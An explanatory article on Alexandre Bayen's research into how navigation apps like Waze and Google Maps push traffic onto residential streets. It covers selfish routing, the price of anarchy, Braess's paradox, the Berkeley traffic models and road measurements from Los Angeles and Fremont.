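# Alexandre Bayen on navigation apps, selfish routing and traffic on residential streets

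## Who Bayen is and what selfish routing means

Alexandre Bayen is a French control theorist and transportation researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, where he is a professor in both the civil engineering and the electrical engineering departments. According to CITRIS, the University of California technology institute he has directed since January 2024, he earned a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford, joined the Berkeley faculty in 2005 and ran the university's Institute of Transportation Studies from 2014 to 2021. In 2008 he and his partners launched Mobile Millennium, a project with Nokia, the map company Navteq and the federal and California transportation departments that used data from GPS-equipped phones to measure traffic in real time. Navigation apps now use the same kind of data. Bayen has also worked for Google, the company behind Google Maps and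 Waze. Cabannes (2022) mentions in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, a Berkeley dissertation that Bayen supervised, that Bayen followed him to Google Research.

Navigation apps such as Waze, Google Maps and Apple Maps use live traffic data to recommend routes. Since about 2016 Bayen has argued that they push cars onto streets never meant for through traffic, because they give each driver the fastest route without accounting for the delay that driver causes others. When enough people follow such advice, he argues, traffic as a whole may slow down too.

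Counting cars is enough to show whether side streets fill up, but the claim about traffic as a whole relies on a theory of route choice much older than smartphones.

### User equilibrium, system optimum and price of anarchy

The version of the theory below comes from Roughgarden and Tardos's *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001), a standard paper by two computer scientists. In the model, a city is a network of road links. Link $e$ takes $t_e(f_e)$ minutes to drive when it carries a flow of $f_e$ cars, and that time never falls as the flow grows. The time on a route $p$ is the sum over its links, $T_p(f)=\sum_{e\in p}t_e(f_e)$. The number of people travelling between each origin and destination is fixed, and each driver is too small a part of the traffic to change the times alone.

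Selfish routing means that each driver minimises their own travel time and ignores the delay they cause others. If everyone does this, traffic settles into a user equilibrium, a state in which no driver can save time by changing route alone:

$$T_p(f)\le T_q(f)\quad\text{for every route } p \text{ in use and every alternative } q \text{ between the same two points.}$$

So all the routes in use between two points take the same amount of time. Traffic engineers also call this state a Wardrop equilibrium, and game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium.

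The theory applies to apps because it makes no difference whether drivers find the fastest route themselves or a program finds it for them. In lecture slides, Bayen (2016) described each app as giving its users the shortest path based on past information, generally without accounting for how its own recommendations affected the network or what competing apps were doing. In his example, the three suggested routes took 55, 56 and 58 minutes. Times this close are roughly what one would expect near a user equilibrium.

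The system optimum is the assignment of drivers to routes, $f^*$, that minimises total travel time, $C(f)=\sum_e f_e\,t_e(f_e)$. The price of anarchy compares the two states:

$$\text{price of anarchy}=\frac{C(f^{\text{equilibrium}})}{C(f^{*})}$$

A value of 1 means that selfish routing adds nothing to total travel time. If a network has several equilibria, the definition uses the worst one, but the choice makes no difference in this model because all equilibria for a given network and demand have the same total travel time.

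The reason the two states differ shows up when one more car enters a link. Total travel time rises by

$$t_e(f_e)+f_e\,t_e'(f_e).$$

The first term is the new driver's own travel time. The second is the extra delay to everybody already on the link, which a selfish driver ignores. For ordinary travel-time curves, drivers would reach the system optimum if they chose routes by the sum of both terms.

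### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou published the classic example in 1920. In a version with times in minutes, drivers making the same trip choose between a wide freeway, which always takes 60 minutes, and a side road, which takes $60x$ minutes when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it.

As long as anyone is still on the freeway, the side road takes less than 60 minutes, so that person would save time by switching. Everyone therefore ends up on the side road, and the trip takes 60 minutes.

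Suppose somebody could assign the routes. The average time, $60(1-x)+60x^2$, is smallest at $x=\tfrac12$, when half the drivers take the freeway and need 60 minutes and the other half take the side road and need 30. The average is then 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is $60/45=4/3$.

Nobody is worse off in this second state than at the equilibrium. The freeway drivers still spend an hour, and the side-road drivers now spend 30 minutes. But the arrangement doesn't last if people are free to choose, because the freeway drivers have a reason to switch to the faster side road. Any scheme for spreading traffic over several routes has to deal with that incentive.

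### How bad it can get

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that selfish routing can raise total travel time to 4/3 of the minimum possible, but no higher, when travel times are linear, meaning that every link takes $a_e f_e+b_e$ minutes with $a_e$ and $b_e$ not negative. This limit holds for networks of any size and shape.

The proof starts with the user equilibrium and removes half the cars from every route. With linear travel times, this halved flow is the best possible way to carry half the traffic, and it takes at least a quarter of the original total time. On Pigou's roads, half a unit of traffic on the side road takes 30 minutes, for a total of 15, compared with 60 before. However the other half of the drivers are then put back, each adds at least as much time to the total as a trip took at the equilibrium, so together they add at least half the original total, which is 30 on Pigou's roads.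 No assignment can therefore get below 75% of the equilibrium's total travel time, and Pigou's optimum, at 45 minutes, is exactly 75%.

Travel times on real roads are not linear, though. A road can absorb many cars with little loss of speed and then jam quickly, and the guarantee does not hold for curves like that. If Pigou's side road takes $60x^p$ minutes, everyone still ends up on it at equilibrium, for an average of 60 minutes, whatever the value of $p$. At $p=100$, the best assignment keeps only about 4.5% of drivers on the freeway, though none of them has any reason to stay there. The other drivers then need well under a minute on the side road, and the overall average drops to about 3.3 minutes. The price of anarchy is about 18, and it grows without limit as $p$ does.

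A side road with an exponent of 100 is a theoretical example. Engineers commonly use a fourth power, and so does the Berkeley group. Cabannes gives the formula as $t=t_0\,(1+0.15\,(f/c)^4)$, where $t_0$ is the time on an empty road and $c$ is the road's capacity. For travel times of this degree, the price of anarchy can be at most about 2.15, so it can exceed 4/3 in the models behind Bayen's argument. Both figures are worst cases over all networks, and the value for a given city may be far lower.

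The guarantee for arbitrary curves is instead that total travel time at the user equilibrium never exceeds that of the best assignment of twice as many cars.

### Braess's paradox

In Pigou's example, selfish routing misses a chance to shorten the average trip, but no driver's trip takes longer than it would on the freeway. The mathematician Dietrich Braess found a case in which adding a road makes every driver's trip longer.

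One unit of traffic goes from A to D, either through B or through C. The links A–B and C–D are narrow and take $60x$ minutes when a fraction $x$ of the traffic uses them. The links B–D and A–C always take 60 minutes. Traffic splits evenly, and every driver needs $30+60=90$ minutes, which is also the system optimum.

Then the city opens a connector from B to C that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go A–B–C–D needs only 60 minutes, so others follow.

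| | Route in use | Time per driver |
|---|---|---|
| Without the connector | half via B, half via C | 90 minutes |
| With the connector, user equilibrium | everyone A–B–C–D | 120 minutes |
| With the connector, system optimum | half via B, half via C | 90 minutes |

Once all the traffic is on A–B–C–D, each narrow link takes 60 minutes and the whole trip takes 120. Going back to an old route would also take 120 minutes, so no driver gains by switching. The best assignment is still the old one, so the price of anarchy has risen from 1 to 4/3.

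The example matters for navigation apps because revealing a shortcut that no one knew about can have the same effect on traffic as building one.

### A measurement from Singapore

Estimates of the price of anarchy from real trips are rare. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) estimated it at between 1.11 and 1.22 for Singapore. If that range reflected selfish routing alone, perfect coordination would save between 10% and 18% of travel time.

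The data came from a national science project in which more than 50,000 students wore a sensor for a week in 2015 and 2016. The sensor took a reading every 13 seconds and found its position from nearby Wi-Fi networks. The researchers picked out the morning trips from home to school, worked out who had travelled by car and who by bus or train, and added up the recorded times. They then divided the total by the times Google Directions gave for the best route. Using Google's times for heavy traffic gave the lower figure, and using those for light traffic gave the higher one.

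The pooled range combines two groups with very different results. The ratio was about 1 for students on public transport and 1.40 to 1.94 for those in cars. The car figures are considerably worse than the pooled range, and they are the relevant ones here because navigation apps route cars.

They are also hard to interpret. Google's light-traffic time is how long a trip takes on nearly empty roads, and no routing of rush-hour traffic could give everyone that time. The high figure therefore includes all congestion, even the part that better routing couldn't remove. The low figure has the opposite problem because Google's heavy-traffic time is for one driver's best route in existing traffic, which is a poor guide to how fast coordinated traffic would move.

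Monnot, Benita and Piliouras seem to have had similar worries. In *Routing Games in the Wild* (August 2017), they called estimating the optimum from data "a perilous task" because it requires the demand between every pair of places and a travel-time curve for every link. They dropped the lower bound and kept the upper one, which they based on near-empty roads. It was 1.34 overall, 1.86 for cars and 1.18 for public transport. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) repeats those three bounds and cautions that students may not represent Singapore's whole population.

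In the 2017 work, students other than the fastest in each group took on average about 6 minutes longer than the quickest neighbour who left for the same school at a similar time by the same kind of transport. Their trips averaged around 29 minutes. Some of the gap is surely noise, but it suggests that Singapore's traffic was at best near a user equilibrium. The ratio describes traffic as the sensors recorded it.

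### What apps can change

Apps don't necessarily make traffic worse, even if they move it toward a user equilibrium and a user equilibrium can be worse than the system optimum, because traffic before the apps was not at the system optimum either. The press tends to run the two statements about user equilibrium together, which makes it sound as though apps must make traffic worse.

An article in *The Atlantic* shows how easily this happens. In the text that Route Fifty reprinted as *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*, Madrigal (2018) explains the price of anarchy well enough as the gap between selfish and socially optimal traffic. But he then writes that Bayen's proposal for apps to deliberately spread drivers over several routes "might help bring down the price of anarchy". Spreading drivers might well reduce total travel time, but it would not change the price of anarchy, because both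 the equilibrium and the optimum depend only on the roads and on who wants to travel where. The app share (the fraction of drivers who follow an app's route) does not affect either. Madrigal's sentence is correct only if the phrase means the ratio of *actual* travel time to the optimum, which is roughly what the Singapore researchers set out to measure.

A *Los Angeles Magazine* piece, excerpted in London Reconnections' *Waze flooding streets to the Nash Equilibrium*, cites Bayen on apps steering traffic toward a Nash equilibrium and describes this as a situation where "everyone loses". That is true of Braess's network with its connector, but on Pigou's roads half the drivers would do no better at the optimum.

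The apps can change how close traffic comes to the equilibrium. If only app users know about the side road in Pigou's example, and everyone else stays on the freeway out of habit, the average trip takes 60 minutes with no app users, 45 with half the drivers on the app, and 60 again with all of them. The time a freeway driver could save by switching falls from 60 minutes to 30 and then to zero, so traffic gets steadily closer to the user equilibrium. Meanwhile, the average trip gets shorter and then longer, and the price of anarchy stays at 4/3.

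The price of anarchy changes with demand and can fall as traffic grows. If traffic on Pigou's roads doubles and the freeway still takes 60 minutes, the ratio falls to about 1.14. At ten times the traffic it is 1.03, since nearly everyone takes the freeway under both selfish and optimal routing. Monnot and colleagues therefore warn that a city with a price of anarchy close to 1 can still be severely congested.

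So the theory alone cannot show whether apps have helped or hurt a particular city, because that depends on how its drivers chose their routes beforehand. In the *Atlantic* article, as excerpted in Geography Education's *mapping apps may make traffic worse* (2018), Bayen said that nobody had yet managed an analysis that could show whether the apps, even where they cause local problems, are better or worse for whole traffic basins.

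## How a rising share of app users changes traffic in the Berkeley models

The Berkeley group first assumed that people driving without navigation apps stick to big roads. In *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016) divided Los Angeles drivers into app users and everyone else, and calculated how traffic changes as the share of app users rises. They meant the results to also cover automated cars, if those cars follow the same kind of directions.

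### The two-class game

App users in this model take the route with the shortest travel time, $T_p(f)$. Other drivers take the route with the lowest perceived cost, in which every minute on a low-capacity road counts as $C$ minutes:

$$\tilde T_p(f)=\sum_{\substack{e\in p\\ \text{high capacity}}}t_e(f_e)\;+\;C\sum_{\substack{e\in p\\ \text{low capacity}}}t_e(f_e),\qquad C>1.$$

The flow $f_e$ includes both kinds of driver, so they delay each other. Traffic is in equilibrium when nobody of either kind can do better by their own measure. For every alternative route $q$ between the same two points, this means

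$$T_p(f)\le T_q(f)\ \text{ if app users take } p,\qquad \tilde T_p(f)\le \tilde T_q(f)\ \text{ if other drivers take } p.$$

In *On learning Game-Theoretical models with Application to Urban Mobility*, a dissertation that Bayen supervised, Thai (2017) classes a road as low-capacity if it can carry fewer than 1,000 vehicles an hour, which is true of about 40% of the links on the Los Angeles map. Thai sets $C$ at 3,000, so for drivers without an app, a minute on a residential street counts as much as 50 hours on a freeway. These drivers therefore avoid small streets wherever they can. They still react to congestion on the big roads, and will change from one freeway to another if that is faster.

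Thai calculated that on empty roads, the routes this habit produces take only 10% longer on average than the fastest ones. The delay is greater in heavy traffic, because the freeways fill up while the side streets stay empty. With no app users, 20% of drivers needed 10–20% longer than they would if everyone had an app, and another 12% needed 20–30% longer.

Finding the equilibrium is harder with two kinds of driver than with one. When all drivers judge roads alike, the equilibrium flows minimise a single convex function, and standard methods find the minimum. In general, no such function exists when drivers judge roads differently. Thai therefore used a variant of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a common method in traffic planning. It calculates travel times for the current flows, puts all drivers of each kind on whichever route now looks best to them, averages the result with the earlier rounds,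 and repeats. The slides for the 2016 paper, *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications* by Thai, Laurent and Bayen, describe convergence as guaranteed for smooth, increasing cost functions. Thai withdrew that assurance in his dissertation, knowing of no convergence proof for this kind of game. The Los Angeles figures may therefore describe only approximate equilibria.

For those figures, the group used a road map with 28,376 links and census survey data on trips between 96,077 pairs of places. As the app share rose, travel times fell and total driving dropped about 10%, from 7.94 to 7.15 million vehicle miles per hour. Meanwhile, driving on low-capacity roads rose by 0.34 million miles per hour, which Thai describes as a threefold increase. If that means it tripled, these roads' share of all miles driven rose from roughly 2% to 7%. Thai also reports a 10% decrease on high-capacity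 roads, but the other figures imply about 14%.

In Bayen's first model, apps make Los Angeles traffic faster overall but leave people who live near the freeways worse off. Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) describes this trade-off fairly, except for the word "throughput". The model holds the number of trips fixed, so apps can shorten trips but can't increase how many the city carries.

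Both halves of the result depend heavily on the assumption about drivers without apps. Because these drivers hardly use small streets, the starting figure for those streets is tiny, and even a modest shift of traffic onto them multiplies it. Thai kept $C$ at 3,000 while varying the app share, so it is unclear how much smaller the increase would be if drivers only mildly disliked side streets. The model also counts locals who know the shortcuts as app users, so Los Angeles had an app share above zero even before smartphones, and the change from 0% to 100% overstates the apps' effect.

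### Closer to equilibrium but slower

Pigou's two roads, with the side road known only to app users, illustrate why the time savings in Los Angeles need not occur elsewhere, though the example is not one of the group's results. If a fraction $a$ of drivers have the app, the average trip takes

$$60(1-a)+60a\cdot a=60(1-a+a^2)\ \text{minutes}.$$

When one more driver gets the app and leaves the freeway, that driver's trip shortens from 60 minutes to $60a$. But the extra car also adds a total of $60a$ minutes to the trips of drivers already on the side road. The switch therefore reduces total travel time only while $a$ is below one half.

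Each freeway driver could save $60-60a$ minutes by switching, while app users could not save any time. Averaged over all drivers, the possible saving is $60(1-a)^2$ minutes. The group calls this the average deviation incentive, and in its earlier papers called it average marginal regret.

| App share | Average trip (minutes) | Average deviation incentive (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 |
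| 25% | 48.75 | 33.75 |
| 50% | 45 | 15 |
| 75% | 48.75 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 |

In the lower half of the table, traffic moves toward the user equilibrium and the average trip gets a third longer.

From 2018 on, Cabannes, Bayen and colleagues used this measure to track what apps do on larger networks. If $h_p$ drivers use route $p$, $T_p^{\min}$ is the fastest time currently available between the same two points, and $D$ is the total number of drivers, the general definition is

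$$\bar\rho(f)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_p h_p\left(T_p(f)-T_p^{\min}(f)\right).$$

The measure is zero only at a user equilibrium. Cabannes points out that comparing total travel time with its equilibrium value would not work as a test, because traffic can match that total without being at equilibrium, as it does at 0% in the table. Calculating the measure requires only the flow and travel time on each link and the number of trips between each pair of places, so nobody has to track individual cars.

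Cabannes proved that the average deviation incentive never rises as the app share grows, and that it reaches zero when everyone uses an app. The proof uses a slightly different two-class game, in which drivers without apps know only some of the routes but judge those by their real travel times. App users are already on the fastest routes, so only the others could save anything:

$$\bar\rho=(1-a)\times(\text{average time gap between other drivers and app users}).$$

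As $a$ rises, fewer drivers face the gap, and the average gap does not widen. The theorem assumes that the app share is the same for every trip and that app users always find the fastest route. It does not establish whether the average trip gets shorter.

### Los Angeles and the I-210

On a test network with one highway and two parallel arterial roads, Cabannes found that traffic reached equilibrium at an app share of just 18%. At that point, enough app users had moved to the arterials that all three routes took equally long, and a higher app share did not change traffic further.

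In the Los Angeles network, with the perceived costs of the 2016 game, the average deviation incentive fell at every step as the app share rose from 0% to 100%. Cabannes also followed one busy trip, from just southeast of Compton to just north of Burbank. At low app shares, almost all app users making this trip took a shortcut through Pasadena. At 35%, people making other trips had filled the shortcut, and it was as slow as two of the other routes. App users abandoned it above that share, which would be different for other trips.

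Both of these are static models, which treat rush hour as a constant flow. To study traffic that changes from minute to minute, the group used Aimsun, a commercial program that simulates each car individually. The simulation covered the I-210 freeway and surrounding roads between Pasadena and Monrovia, with more than 75,000 vehicles entering per hour. App users could change routes on the way, using travel times that the program updated every minute. Other drivers kept to routes from a static user equilibrium, which represented following road signs.

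Travel times on the freeway and the side routes converged as the app share rose, much as the theory predicts. But the average deviation incentive rose slightly at app shares of 30%, 50%, 80% and 90%. The simulated app based its routes on current and past traffic and didn't account for the effect of its own advice. It sent many drivers to a road that looked fast but was slow by the time they had driven it. Cabannes concludes that predictions get worse above an app share of 30% unless apps account for their own influence.

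That is a plausible problem for any popular app, but the evidence for 30% as a general threshold is weak. The increases were small, and Cabannes varied the app share for only one pair of places out of more than 4,000, while all other traffic stayed the same.

### The same roads with opposite results

Cabannes used a network with the same layout as Braess's to show that apps can either help or hurt. One hundred cars drive from A to D. The links A–B and C–D take $1+x/100$ units of time with $x$ cars on them, A–C and B–D always take 2, and the connector B–C takes 0.25.

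Suppose drivers without apps know only the route A–B–C–D. If nobody has an app, all 100 cars take it, and each trip takes $2+0.25+2=4.25$. App users also know A–B–D and A–C–D, and as they spread out, everyone's travel time falls. At equilibrium, half the cars use the connector, a quarter use each of the other two routes, and every trip takes 3.75.

Now suppose drivers without apps know A–B–D and A–C–D but not the connector. If no one uses an app, drivers split evenly between the two routes and each trip takes 3.50, which is also the system optimum. As more drivers use apps and learn of the connector, trips get longer, until everyone's trip again takes 3.75.

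With the same roads, demand and final equilibrium, apps shorten everyone's trip by half a unit of time if drivers previously crowded onto one route, but lengthen it by a quarter of a unit if drivers were already well spread out.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar studied the harmful case independently of the Berkeley group in *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2018). The paradox occurs when some drivers learn about additional roads and their own trips get longer as a result, while other drivers' information stays the same. In the second Braess example, app users save time as long as they make up less than a quarter of the traffic. Above that share, even their trips take longer than the original 3.50. This can't happen on Pigou's roads, because new app users never do worse than they did on the freeway.

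Acemoglu and colleagues proved exactly which network layouts rule out the paradox, and called them "series of linearly independent" networks. In the simplest case, every route between two points has at least one link that no other route uses. Several such networks joined end to end also qualify. For any other layout, some set of travel-time curves produces the paradox. Street grids have many overlapping routes, so the paradox can occur on them, but it may not occur with a particular city's travel times.

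### Accidents and rerouting on the way

In a talk at Berkeley in May 2017, Bayen described a different way that apps can slow traffic. He showed an Aimsun simulation of a freeway after an accident, once with no app users and once with 20% of drivers using apps. According to Route Fifty, in the run with app users, congestion built up at the off-ramps and made traffic on the freeway worse.

The reason is that a side street can take only a limited number of cars from an exit. If too many drivers leave the freeway at once, the queue on the ramp backs up onto the freeway and blocks drivers who meant to stay on it. The drivers trying to avoid the jam then make it longer and also jam the side streets and intersections.

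The static models can't produce this effect because the time on a link depends only on the flow on that link, so a full off-ramp never blocks the road behind it. For the same reason, the 2016 study may overestimate the time savings on days with accidents. The size of any overestimate is hard to judge from Bayen's simulation, since the published description gives no travel times for either case.

Other researchers have raised similar concerns about static models. *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020) argues that models with fixed routing behaviour predict poorly when congestion changes suddenly. In *Impact on Traffic of Route Recommendations*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2024) modelled traffic that changes over time. They found that real-time recommendations can keep traffic stable but make the network less efficient if many drivers follow them, and that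 delayed recommendations can make traffic unstable.

A later simulation from Bayen's group suggests that a moderate amount of rerouting works best. In *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*, Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024) simulated an afternoon in Fremont, California, with about 130,000 vehicles. They varied the share of drivers who change routes on the way and found the best overall performance when 30–60% did so.

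They also modeled congestion like the spread of a disease. Each road section is free-flowing, congested or recovered, and the model estimates how fast congestion spreads and how fast it clears. The ratio of the spreading rate to the clearing rate was lowest, and therefore best, when app users made up 40% of drivers. However, a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour counted as congested at 53, so the ratio partly reflects minor slowdowns.

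These percentages are not directly comparable with the app shares in the 2016 game. In Fremont, the drivers who did not reroute took routes from a user-equilibrium calculation that the program repeated every 15 minutes, so they started their trips well informed and could use side streets. The simulation therefore tests how useful it is to reroute during a trip, and its 0% case does not represent traffic before apps well.

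### Do apps spread traffic or concentrate it?

In the Berkeley models, apps spread traffic from big roads to small ones. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in Florence, Milan and Rome. They simulated the morning peak with 0% to 100% of drivers following recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom.

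When few drivers used apps, traffic spread over slightly more of the road network than when none did. Above a threshold of roughly 25–50% of drivers, traffic used fewer roads as the share of app users rose. When every driver followed the recommendations, traffic used 12–14% fewer road segments in Florence, 4–7% fewer in Milan and 10–14% fewer in Rome. Traffic moved toward highways and major arterials, whose share of carbon dioxide emissions in Milan rose from about 10% to 26%.

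Two differences between the models probably explain much of the disagreement between the Italian and Berkeley results. In the Italian simulations, drivers without apps follow roughly the fastest route, with some random error, and do not particularly avoid small streets. They already use side roads, so apps have less unused capacity there to direct drivers to. The app's recommendations are also based on typical traffic for a future date, so it keeps sending people to a main road that has filled up in the simulation, whereas an app with live data would start to divert them. The Italian results may therefore overstate how much traffic concentrates at high app shares. The Berkeley game may overstate the shift to side streets, because its app users respond perfectly to congestion.

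The two lines of work are closer on overall efficiency. Cornacchia and colleagues found that in heavy traffic, apps cut emissions per vehicle when few drivers used them, but the benefit often shrank as more did. In Rome, Bing Maps eventually raised emissions to 9% above the level without apps. The turning point varied by city and service, and in some cases there was none. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19–22% when everyone used them. Cornacchia and colleagues also cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the company's routing reduced travel time by 6.5% on average.

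All the Berkeley models hold the number of car trips fixed. Cabannes states this assumption and leaves out people who switch from the train to the car, travel at another time or make a trip they would otherwise have skipped. The omission matters most where apps speed up traffic. If they did so in Los Angeles, some people would drive more, which transport researchers call induced demand. The extra trips would cancel part of the 10% saving in miles, and some would use the same residential streets.

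## What Bayen said in public and what was measured on the roads

In *Distributed learning dynamics convergence in routing games*, the slides of a talk Bayen gave in June 2016, Bayen, Krichene and Thai called it the "million dollar question" whether it is good for apps to move traffic toward a user equilibrium. They thought that traffic in many regions was probably worse than at equilibrium and that apps were probably moving it closer. Their tentative answer was yes for traffic as a whole, because the equilibrium was "probably still better than current situation globally", but no for the suburbs, because it shifted congestion into them.

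The group had people play a game to see whether competing companies would reach an equilibrium. Each player ran an imaginary navigation company, divided its drivers among the routes between two points, and saw how long the trips took. Over repeated rounds, the players approached an equilibrium. Real companies may behave differently. Bayen (2017) acknowledged in *Inference and control in routing games*, a talk at MIT on 22 March, that outsiders don't know how the companies' routing programs learn from past traffic.

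The 2016 slides also include a prediction for Pasadena, a city on the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles. If 15% of the freeway's drivers started using Waze overnight, many of them would divert through the city, and travel times there would rise by 17%. Judging by the accompanying chart, that is two or three extra minutes on a three-mile trip.

The 17% comes from the group's static traffic game, not from measurements. The game compares one steady state with another, so it can't support the slides' claim that travel times would go up "instantaneously". When Bayen reused the chart at MIT, he left the 15% out of the text. That slide said travel time in Pasadena "increases by 17%", which is easy to mistake for a measurement.

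That same month, Bayen told the Bay Area radio station KALW that giving people the route that is best for them "doesn't mean that traffic overall is moving more efficiently". In *Driving apps like Waze are creating new traffic problems*, Waze told Wirtschafter that its app "is designed to spread cars out across the grid and alleviate traffic". Bayen agreed that apps can do this at first, but said the problems were "definitely going to get worse" as more drivers used them. Their accounts partly overlap, because an app that spreads cars out also puts more of them on side streets.

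At the Cal Future Forum in Berkeley in May 2017, Bayen showed the simulated freeway accident in which cars leaving for side streets back up onto the freeway. Bliss writes in *Shortcuts*, an essay on Los Angeles traffic, that drivers in the simulation spent more total time in traffic when 20% of them used apps. That result is for one accident on one freeway, but a CityLab passage from November 2019, as excerpted in NextDraft's *Get Your App Out of My Way*, gives the 20% figure and the increase in everyone's time in traffic without mentioning the accident.

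In February 2018 the University of California publicised a video of the talk under the title *Why traffic apps make congestion worse* (Sanders, 2018), a title that presents the matter as settled. But in the *Atlantic* article published a month later and reprinted by Route Fifty, Bayen called the effect on highways and whole traffic systems "an open problem" and added that "we need to be very cautious in our conclusions".

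In the same article he called the problem overlooked and "gonna be much worse". The two remarks are compatible if the second was about side streets, where he considered the harm clear. But the article's evidence for that harm is weaker than it looks. Madrigal writes that Bayen's team had shown residents' concerns to be real, and points to a chart of the minutes drivers spend on "low-capacity roads", taken from a 2016 presentation. The date and the term both match the Los Angeles game, so the chart may come from that model, which assumes that drivers without apps avoid such roads almost completely. Google replied that its algorithm takes several factors into account, including historical data, and that the company was always improving it, but didn't answer whether the apps slow traffic.

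By 2019 Bayen sounded more certain. Shortly before Labor Day that year, *Los Angeles Magazine* published a long article on Waze. Smartup.life's *bypassing the waze maze* credits it to Jonathan Littman. In the passage that London Reconnections excerpts from it, Bayen says that the big navigation apps are "steering toward a Nash equilibrium, and that is not a good thing". Around the same time he told Bliss that he believed apps were creating more problems than they solved in many crowded cities. He said that if public agencies ever subpoenaed the companies, the data "would clearly reveal that". Waze told Bliss that it worked to "spread congestion evenly across public roads".

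### Did Bayen contradict himself?

Taken literally, the statements from 2016 and 2019 conflict. According to the first, moving toward equilibrium is probably an improvement overall, but according to the second, it is not a good thing.

Bayen's 2016 and 2019 statements are easy to reconcile if he was making different comparisons. In 2016 he compared the equilibrium with existing traffic. In 2019 he may have been comparing it with the system optimum, and almost any user equilibrium looks bad by that standard. Or he may have been thinking mainly of the side streets, where he had expected harm from the start. The half-sentence in the excerpt is too short to tell which he meant. The claim beside it that "everyone loses" is Littman's.

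Neither reading covers what Bayen told Bliss about the net effect in whole cities. A growing app share is probably the better explanation for that claim. Bayen had told KALW that apps help initially, and Bliss reports that he saw a limit to the benefit as more people used them. Pigou's roads show the same pattern, but even there the average trip takes no more time with everyone on the app than with no apps. So the growth in app use could explain why apps had become less helpful, but it isn't enough to show that cities would be better off without them.

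To support that claim, Bayen needed a comparison with traffic without apps, and he was relying on data he had not seen. Ioannis Paschalidis, a traffic researcher at Boston University, was more cautious. He told Bliss it was "plausible" that apps worsen congestion, because drivers with accurate information are better at being selfish. Bayen's caution in 2018 seems to fit the evidence on whole regions better than his statements in 2019.

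### Traffic counts on the I-210

The group's best road data come from the same freeway as the Pasadena prediction. Cabannes looked at five eastbound routes from northwest Pasadena to Azusa that Google Maps regularly suggested in 2017. One followed the I-210, and the other four mainly used arterial roads.

The most striking result is the rise in traffic at two of the freeway's exits. California counts cars with loop detectors, coils of wire in the pavement that register each passing vehicle. Cabannes found that the median evening-peak flow on March weekdays rose by half at the Michillinda Avenue exit between 2013 and 2017, and tripled at the Baldwin Avenue exit between 2014 and 2017. Google Maps often sent drivers to both exits. Cabannes concedes that some of the increase may reflect more people travelling to Arcadia, the city around the Baldwin Avenue exit, but doubts that this explains all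 of it.

Cabannes also used travel times from INRIX, a traffic data company. On the afternoon of 10 March 2014, the freeway slowed from 3:30 until it was no longer faster than the other routes, and from 4 to 5 pm all five routes took almost equally long. He reads this as a user equilibrium and as a sign that some drivers were following live traffic information. The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from a single afternoon, and commuters who know the area well could produce it without an app.

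Averaged over many weeks, the gap in travel time between the freeway and the side roads grew from 2014 to 2015, even though the times converged on that one afternoon. Cabannes averaged travel times between 4:30 and 5:30 pm from January to June 2014 and again in 2015. The freeway took about 15 minutes in both years, while the other routes became about 20% slower, or roughly five minutes, which implies that they took some 25 minutes in 2014 and 30 in 2015.

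On an average day, then, a driver going all the way to Azusa would have lost time by leaving the freeway, and a good app would not have recommended it. The extra traffic on the side roads may have come from drivers going only part of the way, from detours on unusually bad days, or from local trips. Cabannes also warns that some dips in the 2014 times may be flaws in the data. If they are, the real slowdown was smaller than 20%.

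Cabannes offers two explanations for why the freeway did not get any faster if cars were leaving it. New drivers may have taken the freed space, which would be induced demand. Or the cars that left may have been too few to notice on a freeway where each lane can carry about 2,000 an hour. The same number of cars makes far more difference on a small street, since American engineers design urban local roads for fewer than 700 vehicles a day.

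### What a loop detector misses

A loop detector counts cars at one point and doesn't record where they came from or where they are going. A driver who leaves the freeway at Baldwin Avenue may live there, be going shopping, or rejoin the freeway two miles later. Only the last case is cut-through traffic, meaning vehicles that use local streets to pass through an area where their trip neither starts nor ends. The counts also don't show which drivers were using an app.

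The detector at the exit from the I-680 freeway to Mission Boulevard in Fremont counted only 14% of the traffic between 2014 and 2019, so Cabannes could not repeat the analysis there.

Trajectory data would solve part of the problem, because researchers can separate through traffic from local trips when licence-plate cameras or GPS traces follow individual cars through the network. According to one traffic study of this kind, 10% of the traffic that should have been on the I-680 in the afternoon rush hours of 2019 was using Mission Boulevard or Paseo Padre Parkway instead. In nearby Pleasanton, according to another study, cut-through traffic made up 84% of the cars on Laurel Creek Drive in 2016.

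Even these figures don't measure the effect of apps. Drivers took shortcuts before smartphones, and Pleasanton was already trying to keep commuters off its local roads around 2000. A plate camera can show that a car went straight through a neighbourhood, but not whether its driver was following Waze. The app companies' records could. With traces from before and after apps became common, researchers could check whether app users cut through more often than other people making the same trips, and how much time everyone else gained or lost. Cabannes knew of no traffic control centre or city engineer in the United States or Europe with such data. The main reasons are that collecting it is expensive and raises privacy concerns.

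### Fremont

Fremont lies between Silicon Valley's jobs and the suburbs where many of the workers live. Rose-Margaret Itua, who taught engineering at a college there, told Wirtschafter that she often needed 40 minutes to drive one mile along Mission Boulevard to I-680. She had taken her son out of piano lessons because she could no longer pick him up from school in time. An elderly resident said she tried not to leave the house after 2 pm.

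Itua had once used Google Maps to find quieter streets, but gave up when other drivers did the same and "everyone" got stuck there too. This illustrates a user equilibrium, in which commuters can still take the shortcut but save no time. Waze was also sending drivers off Mission Boulevard and back onto it near the freeway entrance. The returning drivers had to queue at a traffic light, and each group that triggered it delayed the people who had stayed on the main road.

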